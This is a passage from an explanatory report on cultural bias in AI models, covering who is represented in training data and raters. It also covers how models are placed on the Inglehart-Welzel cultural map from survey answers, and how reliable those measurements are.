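Nayeem and Rafiei compared these shares with an even split, which is a questionable baseline because most native English speakers are American, so an American share above half is unsurprising. But schools and governments in India, Nigeria and many other countries use conventions closer to British ones, and the English of these countries appears to have little weight in the data. Spelling is also an imperfect sign of where text comes from, since an Indian writer may well choose American forms for an international audience.

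Image captions can name the place directly. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) studied English captions mentioning 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three datasets used to train image models. An AI model picked out place names and matched them to countries using a geographical database. In tests on captions with known answers, 91 to 97 percent of the countries it named were correct. The researchers then removed images that did not show the thing mentioned in the caption.

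In Re-LAION, one of the datasets, 77.2 percent of the captions with a location came from 15 countries. Across all three datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 percent of captions with a location, compared with 3.8 percent for Africa and 1.8 percent for South America. Those three countries have about 5.5 percent of the world's people, so their combined representation ratio is nearly 9. Africa's is 0.2 and South America's is about 0.3.

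The number of captions for a country correlated strongly with the size of its economy, at 0.82. It also depended on language, as South America's share was 1.8 percent in English captions and 26.4 percent in Spanish ones. Captions identify the place in the picture rather than the photographer, and tourists take many pictures of poorer countries. Countries with more images didn't necessarily have more varied ones.

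Auditors can also ask who publishes the text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the FineWeb collections against a list of state media, which includes both government mouthpieces and independent public broadcasters. They found 118 million articles. State media made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, but much more of the text in some smaller languages:

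| Language | State media's share of pages | Share of those pages from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 percent | 58.5 percent |
| Belarusian | 7.8 percent | 59.9 percent |
| Hausa | 7.0 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Khmer | 6.8 percent | 85.1 percent |
| Amharic | 6.5 percent | 43.7 percent |
| Arabic | 5.3 percent | 83.3 percent |

A model that learns Khmer from these pages gets a substantial amount of its text from outlets the Cambodian government controls, so adding pages in a language doesn't guarantee a wider range of views. Publishers' decisions can also narrow the range. Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The last part of that rise came after many independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, which affects the exact figures,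 but the rise is also large with 2022 labels, from 33 to 82 percent.

### Which parts of culture the text covers

A web crawl could contain many Kenyan pages and still have little about Kenyan family life. To look for such gaps, Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted topics into 14 cultural categories. Some cover ideas, such as knowledge, values and artifacts, and others cover language or social life, such as people's goals when they communicate.

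The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 locales and used software to group them into topics, about 135 per locale. A second program matched each topic to one of the 14 categories by comparing it with their descriptions, and an AI model then confirmed or changed the match. For example, "Christian Religion" in American English went under values, and "Restaurant Dining" under concepts.

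The category labels are unreliable. Two people who sorted 100 topics by hand agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 85 topics where they could agree on a label together, the final automatic label matched theirs 22.4 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing among 14 categories.

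The finding that text in the same language covers different subjects in different regions holds up fairly well despite this weakness. The researchers measured the difference between two locales' mixes of categories on a scale where 0 means identical. Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic were 0.079 apart, and Indian and American English were 0.071 apart. When the researchers randomly split a single locale's documents in half, the halves were almost always less than 0.002 apart. The differences between locales remained after the researchers randomly reshuffled labels to simulate the observed error rate, but could still reflect which websites dominate each locale.

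Al Ghussin and colleagues labeled 277 cultural benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) using the same categories, languages and regions. Pairing the 14 categories with 19 world regions gave 266 combinations. Every combination had at least 50 documents, but 56 combinations, or 21 percent, had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked benchmarks for 11 categories, Central America for 10, Central Asia for 7 and Middle Africa for 6. Values and social life had more gaps than factual knowledge, which is easier to turn into test questions.

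Fifty documents out of 30.9 billion is a very low threshold, and it hides local gaps within large regions. Chichewa, a major language of Malawi, had only 546 documents from that country and fell below the threshold in all 14 categories. Of all combinations of locale and category, 63.9 percent had enough text but no benchmark, and 7.7 percent had neither. The two people who sorted the benchmarks into categories often chose different sets, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

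An earlier version of the analysis seemed to show that the Caribbean had no adequate text in any category. The researchers had used only about 2% of the English documents, and most Caribbean text is in English. The gap disappeared when they included the rest. An auditor who works from a sample can easily conclude that a culture is missing from the full dataset when it is only missing from the sample.

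### Does scarce text cause narrow output?

A model will presumably give poor answers about a culture that rarely appears in its training text. To test this, researchers need both the model's answers and that text. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, a small model whose developers published its training data. They had it complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", collecting 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing.

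They then searched the training documents for each food or garment in the answers. They counted an item as memorised for a culture if unusually many documents linked it to that culture, compared with other cultures. Miso soup, for example, was memorised for Japan.

Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised clothing items. The model also assigned items from well-documented cultures to other cultures, such as kimonos to Koreans. For food, cultures that appeared in fewer documents were assigned more of these items.

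This partly supports the claim that scarce text leads to narrow output. The correlations leave more than half of the variation in rank between cultures unexplained. Some of the difference may be real, since not every people has distinctive everyday clothing. Generic items, such as chicken or jeans, made up 79 percent of the food answers and 91 percent of the clothing answers. Nearly all the generic garments were at least 1,000 times as common in the training text as the memorised ones. More text about a poorly documented culture would probably help the model learn its dishes, but the model might still give generic answers such as "chicken" most of the time.

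OLMo-7B is also old and weak by current standards, and the study didn't test the effect of changing the training data. According to Li, Haider and colleagues, Waight and colleagues (2026) did test this by training models further on Chinese state media, which made the models more favourable towards the Chinese government. This shows that training text can shift a model's opinions, but not that a lack of text narrows them.

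Translation research shows a similar link between data and ability. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold increase in share went with roughly the same improvement in quality. But newer models are closing the gap for languages with little text, and some developers invest in these languages while others exclude them. A language's share of web text therefore limits what a model can learn less than the correlation suggests.

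The evidence is strongest for omission, where a model lacks knowledge of a place. It is weaker for concentration, because a model may already know about traditional values but leave them out of its default answers, and training it on more text about them might not change that. To test this directly, researchers could train two models that differ only in the amount of training text about one culture, then compare their knowledge and their default answers.

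### Who rates the answers

Post-training uses much smaller datasets than pretraining, so a few thousand people can have a large influence. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh, Cherep and colleagues, December 2024) reports an audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. The datasets dated from 1990 to 2024 and came from organisations in 67 countries. The number of languages had grown, but the balance between languages and between regions had not improved significantly since 2013. Small datasets in new languages can't change the balance much when English datasets grow too.

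*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's raters in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and 19 answered a survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent of respondents, and Americans 17 percent. The ratings reflected more than the raters' own values, because OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and chose raters partly for agreeing with the researchers' own judgements. Hiring raters from more countries may therefore change little if they all follow the same instructions.

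Academic projects have tried to record what people in different places prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield, Röttger and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. It links each rating to the participant's background, so researchers can see how the choice of raters affects which model ranks highest. But with an average of 20 people per country, PRISM can't describe most national populations. Participants also needed English and access to an online recruitment platform.

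Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in only the five countries they surveyed, but participants could use their own languages. Those countries have about a quarter of the world's people, and none is in Africa.

Both datasets are public, so any developer can train on them. Neither shows who rated the answers for today's commercial models.

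### Who writes the principles

Developers also use AI models as raters, so the written principles behind the ratings matter more. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model rates possible answers against a list of principles, and these ratings replace many human ones. Anthropic's 2023 list for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. It also included principles about considering non-Western perspectives, but Anthropic staff chose the sources and wording.

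*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) tested a more public process. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers trained a model on the result. The experiment widened the range of people writing the principles, but only within one country.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, again written mainly by its own staff. One of its stated aims is for Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, but only tests of Claude's answers can show whether training achieves this. A principle such as respecting a user's autonomy can also produce different advice depending on how much weight the model gives to family obligations, even if nobody intended the principle to favour one culture.

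### What developers keep private

Li, Goel and colleagues could trace OLMo's answers because its training text is public. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their training text. They also don't report which web pages they keep after filtering, how much text each language contributes, or how much comes from books, licensed archives and other AI models. Outsiders can't see how many people rate the answers, where those people live, which languages they work in, or what full instructions they receive.

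Public web data is a poor guide to the text developers train on. Nayeem and Rafiei cite English shares of about 93 percent for the training text of GPT-3, 89.7 percent for Llama 2 and nearly 90 percent for Claude 2, all models from 2023 or earlier. These are about twice the English share of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. A share of text isn't the same as a share of pages, but developers' choices probably made the training data considerably more English than the archive. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether that is still true. The companies could settle the question by publishing each language's share of their training text, and they could also publish the number of raters in each country. They could do both without releasing the text or naming anyone.

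## Placing a model among countries by its survey answers

Training data limits what a model can learn but doesn't show which values the model expresses. Researchers measure those values by asking the model questions that people in many countries have already answered, usually from the World Values Survey. The best-known method then places the model on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map as if it were another country.

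### From ten answers to a point on the map

A country's position on the map depends on ten survey questions. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five versions of OpenAI's GPT:

| Question | Possible answers | Axis it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | Four options, from very to not at all | Survival to self-expression |
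| Can you trust most people? | Yes, or you need to be very careful | Survival to self-expression |
| Have you signed a petition? | Have done, might do, would never do | Survival to self-expression |
| How justifiable is homosexuality? | 1 to 10 | Survival to self-expression |
| What should the country's main aims be: order, more say for people in government decisions, fighting rising prices, or free speech? | First and second choice | Survival to self-expression |
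| How important is God in your life? | 1 to 10 | Traditional to secular |
| How justifiable is abortion? | 1 to 10 | Traditional to secular |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | Four options, from very to not at all | Traditional to secular |
| Would greater respect for authority be a good thing? | Good, don't mind, bad | Traditional to secular |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? | Up to five from a list of eleven | Traditional to secular |

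Each prompt began by describing the model as, for example, "an average human being" or "a world citizen", and limited its reply to one of the listed answers. A model's answers can change with the wording, so Tao and colleagues averaged the results over ten such descriptions for all but the oldest version. They also set the models to give their most probable answer every time.

None of these descriptions is entirely neutral. A model has no nationality and has never signed a petition, so it has to answer questions about national pride and petitions as an imagined person.

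Most of the answers are already numbers, but the researchers then need a coding rule for two questions. For national aims, people score highest if they choose free speech and more say in government, and lowest if they choose order and stable prices. For children's qualities, choosing independence and determination moves the score in one direction, and choosing obedience and religious faith moves it in the other.

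Because the questions use different scales, the researchers standardise each answer by subtracting the human average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Suppose people rate homosexuality 4 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answers 10 gets a score of (10 − 4) ÷ 3 = 2.

Principal component analysis reduces the ten scores to two by finding the weighted sums of the answers, called components, that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. Tao and colleagues ran it on 393,536 survey responses from 2005 to 2022, and the first two components captured 39 percent of the variation. Inglehart and Welzel reported a much higher figure, 70 percent or more, because theirs measures variation between national averages, and averaging removes the disagreements within each country.

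The model's answers play no part in choosing the weights. The researchers multiply its ten standardised scores by the weights they found for people, add up the results to get its two component scores (PC1 and PC2), and rescale them to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Higher values of x mean more self-expression, and higher values of y mean more secular values. A country's position is the average for its respondents. The distance between the model and a country then follows from Pythagoras' theorem, as in this example with invented component scores:

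| | PC1 | PC2 | x | y | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.55 | 1.28 | – |
| Rich Western country | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.37 | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| Low-income country | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.71 | −1.14 | 4.06 |

The model is 3.26 units further along the horizontal axis than the low-income country and 2.42 units higher on the vertical axis. The squares of these differences add up to 16.48, so the distance between the two is the square root of that, 4.06.

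Real distances can be just as uneven. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 3.95 from Ghana. If the component scores have the usual standard deviation of 1, the distance to Ghana is 2.2 to 2.5 standard deviations of individual opinion worldwide.

### The first comparisons

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest large comparisons, used 262 survey variables rather than the map's ten questions. It compared GPT's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from GPT to each question, about as many as the survey collects in a country. GPT's nearest neighbours were the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

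Atari and colleagues also calculated how closely GPT's answers followed each nation's average answers. GPT resembled nations less the farther they were culturally from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a published distance on the cultural fixation index. Resemblance correlated even more strongly with income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index, at 0.85 for each. The results fit the claim that GPT resembles rich countries at least as well as they fit the claim that it resembles the United States.

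The pattern extended beyond opinions to how GPT grouped words and described people. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while others pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. Among 31 human populations, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Atari and colleagues also asked GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, as people in Western countries tend to, instead of family and social roles. A prompt that asks for "an average human being" may therefore produce answers typical of a Western person.

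Tao and colleagues later extended their own study to GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and compared all five versions with 107 countries and territories:

| Model | Average distance from all countries | Nearest country | Furthest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) |
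| GPT-4o | 2.42 | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) |

GPT-3, from 2020, had an average distance of 2.39, so OpenAI's models were no closer to the average country after four years of development. All five versions leaned towards self-expression, but they varied more on the secular axis.

The averages probably understate the gap. Tao and colleagues had to leave out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, where the survey had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions. All five have Muslim majorities, and the models were furthest from the map's African-Islamic group.

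### Twenty-five newer models

In June 2026, The Economist put survey questions to 25 frontier models, the most capable available, and placed them on the same map. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with excerpts from the article, reports that most of the models fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, generally further into it than the Western democracies already there. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also scored high on self-expression, but its answers on religion made it more traditional than nearly every country.

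Models from the same laboratory could be far apart. In *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the models' range on the secular axis. R1 was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was next to Qwen 3.6 Flash, from China's Alibaba. Tunguz attributes the similarities to shared training data and the differences to post-training, a plausible explanation that outsiders can't check.

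The Economist's test included Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie rated God as extremely important, responded that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", and put more weight on law and order than any of the frontier models did. This suggests that a model can acquire quite different values from different text, although Talkie's developers presumably also trained it differently in other ways.

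### Western, or outside the human range?

Most models differ from the average country in the same direction as Western countries do, but many go further in that direction than any Western country. "Western" therefore describes the direction of the difference more accurately than the models' position.

A model can fall outside the range of countries and still be within the range of individual people. A country's position is an average over thousands of people who disagree, while a model may give the same answer every time. Suppose 70 percent of people in a very liberal country rate homosexuality 10 out of 10 and the rest rate it 5. The national average is 8.5, so a model that always answers 10 is beyond that average even though it gives the same answer as most people there. If it answers the other nine questions with similar consistency, it can end up beyond every country on the map. To find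 out whether anyone answers as the model does, researchers would have to compare it with individual respondents, whose scores the method already produces.

Some evidence suggests that models also combine answers in unusual ways. Atari and colleagues found that GPT was unlike every human population on the third and fourth components of their data. This comparison also used populations rather than individuals, so some people may still have the same combination of views as GPT.

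"Western" describes the models' answers better than "American" does. McIntyre (2026), in *The world’s leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, reports that the Toronto company Transformer Lab found leading models often closer to Canadian than to American opinion on social and political questions. In The Economist's test, every model was closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's, and a model that is consistently closer to one half of a divided country will differ from that country's average.

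Zhou and colleagues separately tested the five parts of the WEIRD label (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). For each of five models, they ranked countries by how similar their survey answers were to the model's, then compared this ranking with a ranking of countries on each part. The democracy ranking was the closest match for all five models. Naming the countries nearest to a model, and the questions on which it differs from them, is more informative than calling it Western.

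### Asking for percentages instead of one answer

Models look less extreme when researchers ask them for a spread of opinion. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, gave eight models 144 survey questions and had them divide 100 percent among the possible answers. They compared each result with the actual answers in 66 countries and regions, using a score based on Wasserstein distance:

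alignment = 1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

The final score is the average of the formula's results across all questions. GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, whose pattern was similar to that of other models such as GPT-4, scored highest for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Canada was also in the top six. China was in the bottom six, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

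The difference between these scores is substantial, even though they look close together. On a question with four options, answers would have to move an average of 0.64 steps to match at a score of 0.786, about twice as far as the 0.31 steps at a score of 0.897.

A model can score high for a country without favouring it, because some countries hold opinions near the world average and almost any moderate set of answers will be close to theirs. Liu and colleagues therefore checked whether the average of all countries' answers matched each country better than DeepSeek-R1 did. The average was the better match for most countries, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, for which the model had scored high. DeepSeek-R1 was the better match for some rich countries, and the two matched the United States about equally well.

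Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 expresses roughly an average view across countries and is not very sensitive to any particular one. This seems to conflict with The Economist's map, but the difference probably comes partly from the method. A model that must give one answer can give an extreme one every time, while a model that must give percentages will usually assign some to each option. Single answers are therefore better evidence of what a user will see, and percentages are better evidence of how the model represents disagreement.

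The researchers also found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest survey wave better than the two before it. They checked this only for countries that each model matched about as well as the world average did, so the result doesn't rule out that the models represent other countries in an outdated way, as *ChronoCulture* found for many survey items.

### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

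Most early studies tested American models, so they couldn't show whether a developer's location affects its models' answers. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. They used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral priorities. Every model they could score answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

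The researchers measured similarity in survey answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The models' average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Four questions contributed most to the gap. Americans and the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits illegally. These figures exclude five models that refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

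The moral questionnaire is harder to interpret. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, presumably because the Chinese participants disagreed more with one another. But all 20 models were closer to the Americans by a much larger margin, mainly because of questions about caring for others, which Americans and the models rated higher than Chinese participants did.

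Haslett and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers rely on largely English web text and on the American practice of training models to be "harmless". Some may also train their models on the output of American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. The study compared only two countries, so it can't show whether the models are closer to Americans than to, say, Canadians or Germans.

A developer's location does seem to matter for politics. An analysis of how models portray political figures, reported by the psychology news site PsyPost, found that Chinese models were more favourable to figures associated with state stability and more critical of people whom China regards as dissidents. The Economist found that a Chinese model disagreed strongly with the others about Taiwan's independence. Chinese developers may be controlling their models' answers on sensitive political subjects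 while leaving answers about sex, family and punishment much as the training text shaped them.

### Estimating other people's morals

A model whose own answers resemble those of Finns could still describe Nigerian values accurately. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* by asking models to estimate the moral values of 48 nations and comparing the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. Participants rated statements about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

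Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models most consistently underestimated concern for equality and purity.

Zewail and colleagues compare this pattern to human stereotyping, in which people see groups like their own as more virtuous than other groups. The pattern differs from having Western values by default, because a model that gave American answers for everyone would not overestimate how strongly Americans feel.

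The results held up when the researchers surveyed 4,666 more people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in local languages. They found a similar pattern using a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. Some of the models' apparent error may come from failing to predict how readily people in each country choose the top of a rating scale. The main survey was online, so it probably missed many poorer and less educated people. The main tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

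### Is closeness to every population a good goal?

A different problem is that a model can come closer to some populations by adopting their prejudices. In the human rights study described earlier, Zhou and colleagues had three AI models judge whether each survey answer conflicted with an article of a human rights charter, and counted a conflict when at least two found one. In a check of 150 answers, these verdicts matched the researchers' own for 91 percent.

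The table lists the models from most to least similar to Western countries. The similarity scores are rank correlations, and the other columns give the percentage of answers that conflicted with each charter:

| Model | Similarity to Western countries | Universal Declaration | Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
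| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The table only partly supports the study's conclusion that less WEIRD models conflict with human rights more often. The reported difference of 2 to 4 percent, meaning percentage points, holds only in comparison with GPT-4. Qwen conflicted with the Universal Declaration as often as GPT-3.5 did and slightly less often than Llama-3. Qwen and BLOOM conflicted with the Asian charter less often than GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 did. BLOOM also had fewer conflicts than GPT-3.5 with the Arab and African charters.

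Five models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in much more than their cultural leanings. BLOOM dates from 2022 and probably had much less safety training than GPT-4. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM also served as the three judges, so each helped assess its own answers.

Individual questions show the problem more clearly than the totals. When asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, 91 percent of New Zealanders answered "never", compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. GPT-3.5 also answered "never", and moving it closer to Tajikistan on this question would make it worse.

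A model's single default position can't be close to every country on the cultural map. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so the two countries are at least 3.90 apart, and any point on the map is at least 1.95 from one of them.

Some gaps deserve correcting. When asked whether the police and military interfere in people's private lives in the neighbourhood, GPT-3.5 answered "not at all". In Singapore, 77 percent of people gave a similar answer, but only 23 percent did in Kenya. This question is about experience, and a model that assumes Singapore's conditions will mislead many Kenyans. Questions about how much weight to give faith, family or independence are different because reasonable people disagree about them, and a model can present more than one view.

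Cultural distance adds all these differences together, so if a developer reduces a model's distance from Kenya or Tajikistan, readers can't tell from the number alone whether the model now describes local conditions better or has become more tolerant of domestic violence.

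## Checking that a model's position is more than noise

A model's answers to the cultural map's ten questions can change for reasons unrelated to values, so researchers need to know how far its position would move if they repeated the test or asked the questions slightly differently.

### What can change a model's answer

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave ten commercial models questions from the European Social Survey, asking each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 percent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 percent.

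Researchers can switch off the randomness by making the model always take the most probable next word, as Tao and colleagues did. The result is repeatable but may not be typical. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged the squared differences between small models' answers and those of several countries. On this measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. With random sampling, a Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as other Western populations are. Without it, the same model was 0.188 away, much further than Germany is from Iran. Libovický needed about 100 samples to get a stable figure, while most earlier studies used between one and ten.

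Changes in wording usually have a smaller effect. *The Generation Gap* (2024), a study of age bias, used eight versions of a prompt for 249 World Values Survey questions. The answers to 56.3 percent of the questions were inconsistent, but for 95.5 percent of them, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours.

Reordering the answer options can change a model's answers more than rewording the instructions does. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer. On opinion questions, consistency was 0.89 when they paraphrased the instructions and 0.33 when they reordered the options. The 0.33 may be too low because the scoring may not have accounted for the options' new positions. That could explain why reordering also cut consistency to 0.49 on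 factual questions, which models of this kind usually get right.

But other studies also found large order effects. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale and found that a small model's average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested 43 early models and found that their answers were close to random once the order of the options varied. Random answers can still resemble those of a real population if that population is evenly divided.

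The set of answer options also affects the probabilities a model gives. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) describes a test in which PaLM, a 2022 Google model, rated the importance of family. The model gave "very important" a probability of 84 percent and "not very important" 7 percent. After Johnson removed "not at all important", an option with little probability, the figures changed to 75 and 15 percent.

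Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When the researchers added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison among 11 countries. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial, because training may have taught it to choose a neutral answer whenever one is available. But because the ranking depended on the response format, it is weak evidence of a settled preference.

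In the few comparisons available, the language of the question seems to matter less than these choices. Libovický used prompts in English, German and Czech, and found only weak links between a prompt's language and how well the answers matched countries where it is spoken. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting in a country's language modestly improved the match.

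### Comparing noise with the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the effects of sampling, wording and tone together. They put the cultural map's ten questions to 12 models and built the map from 88 countries with complete data. Following Tao and colleagues, their prompts described the model in ten ways. Each description came in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, making 30 versions. Friendly prompts invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and combative ones told it to be direct and decisive. They also ran one neutral prompt ten times to measure how much the answers varied by chance.

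They then calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (sampling noise + wording noise) ÷ spread between models

Sampling noise is the standard deviation across the ten repeated runs, and wording noise is the standard deviation across the 30 prompt versions. The spread between models is the standard deviation of their average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

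Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, rated how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its sampling noise was 1.48 and its wording noise was 1.37, while the spread between models was 1.46. The ratio of noise to spread is (1.48 + 1.37) ÷ 1.46, or 1.95, so a single answer from Yi-6B can't show whether it is more accepting of abortion than other models. Adding the two kinds of noise is cautious. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a lower ratio of 1.38.

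Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because of refusals. Of the other 117 combinations, 49 had a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. The question about abortion was the least reliable, with a median ratio of 1.38, and the one about children's qualities was the most reliable, with a median of 0.

The table gives each model's position in the neutral tone, with self-expression as x and secular values as y:

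| Model | x | y | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
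| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | – | – | 4 of 9 |

Claude's figures are minimums. The researchers ran it at settings that always produce the same answer, so its sampling noise is zero by design.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, about as far as the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from two leading companies. Those two models are 2.38 units apart on the horizontal axis and 0.21 on the vertical, or about 2.39 in a straight line.

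Mistral-7B moved the most, but part of its movement may reflect which prompts it answered, because it gave no usable answer about God or abortion in 12 of the 30 versions. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. The combative tone raised the models' secular scores by 0.51 on average.

These distances are also hard to compare with those in Tao and colleagues' study. Nguyen and Ahmad calculated the map's axes from country averages, while Tao and colleagues used individual respondents. Both rescaled the results with the same formula despite this difference, so a unit on one map may not equal a unit on the other.

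### Reliability and validity

The signal in the ratio is the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose every model rates abortion between 7 and 8, while people in one country rate it 2 on average. The models hardly differ from each other, so even slight noise would push the ratio above 1, although every model is far from that country. To judge whether a model differs from a country, researchers should compare the noise with the gap between the model and the country.

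The ratio also applies to single answers, and an average of many answers is more precise. If Yi-6B's answers to the 30 prompts were independent, its wording noise of 1.37 would leave an uncertainty of 1.37 ÷ √30, or 0.25, in their average. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of tone, though, because friendly prompts and combative prompts can produce different average answers.

The ratio can also be low when a model's answers are unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 on the question about homosexuality, even though 25 of the 29 other prompt versions produced a different answer from the first version. The ratio was low because the models differed so much from one another on this question.

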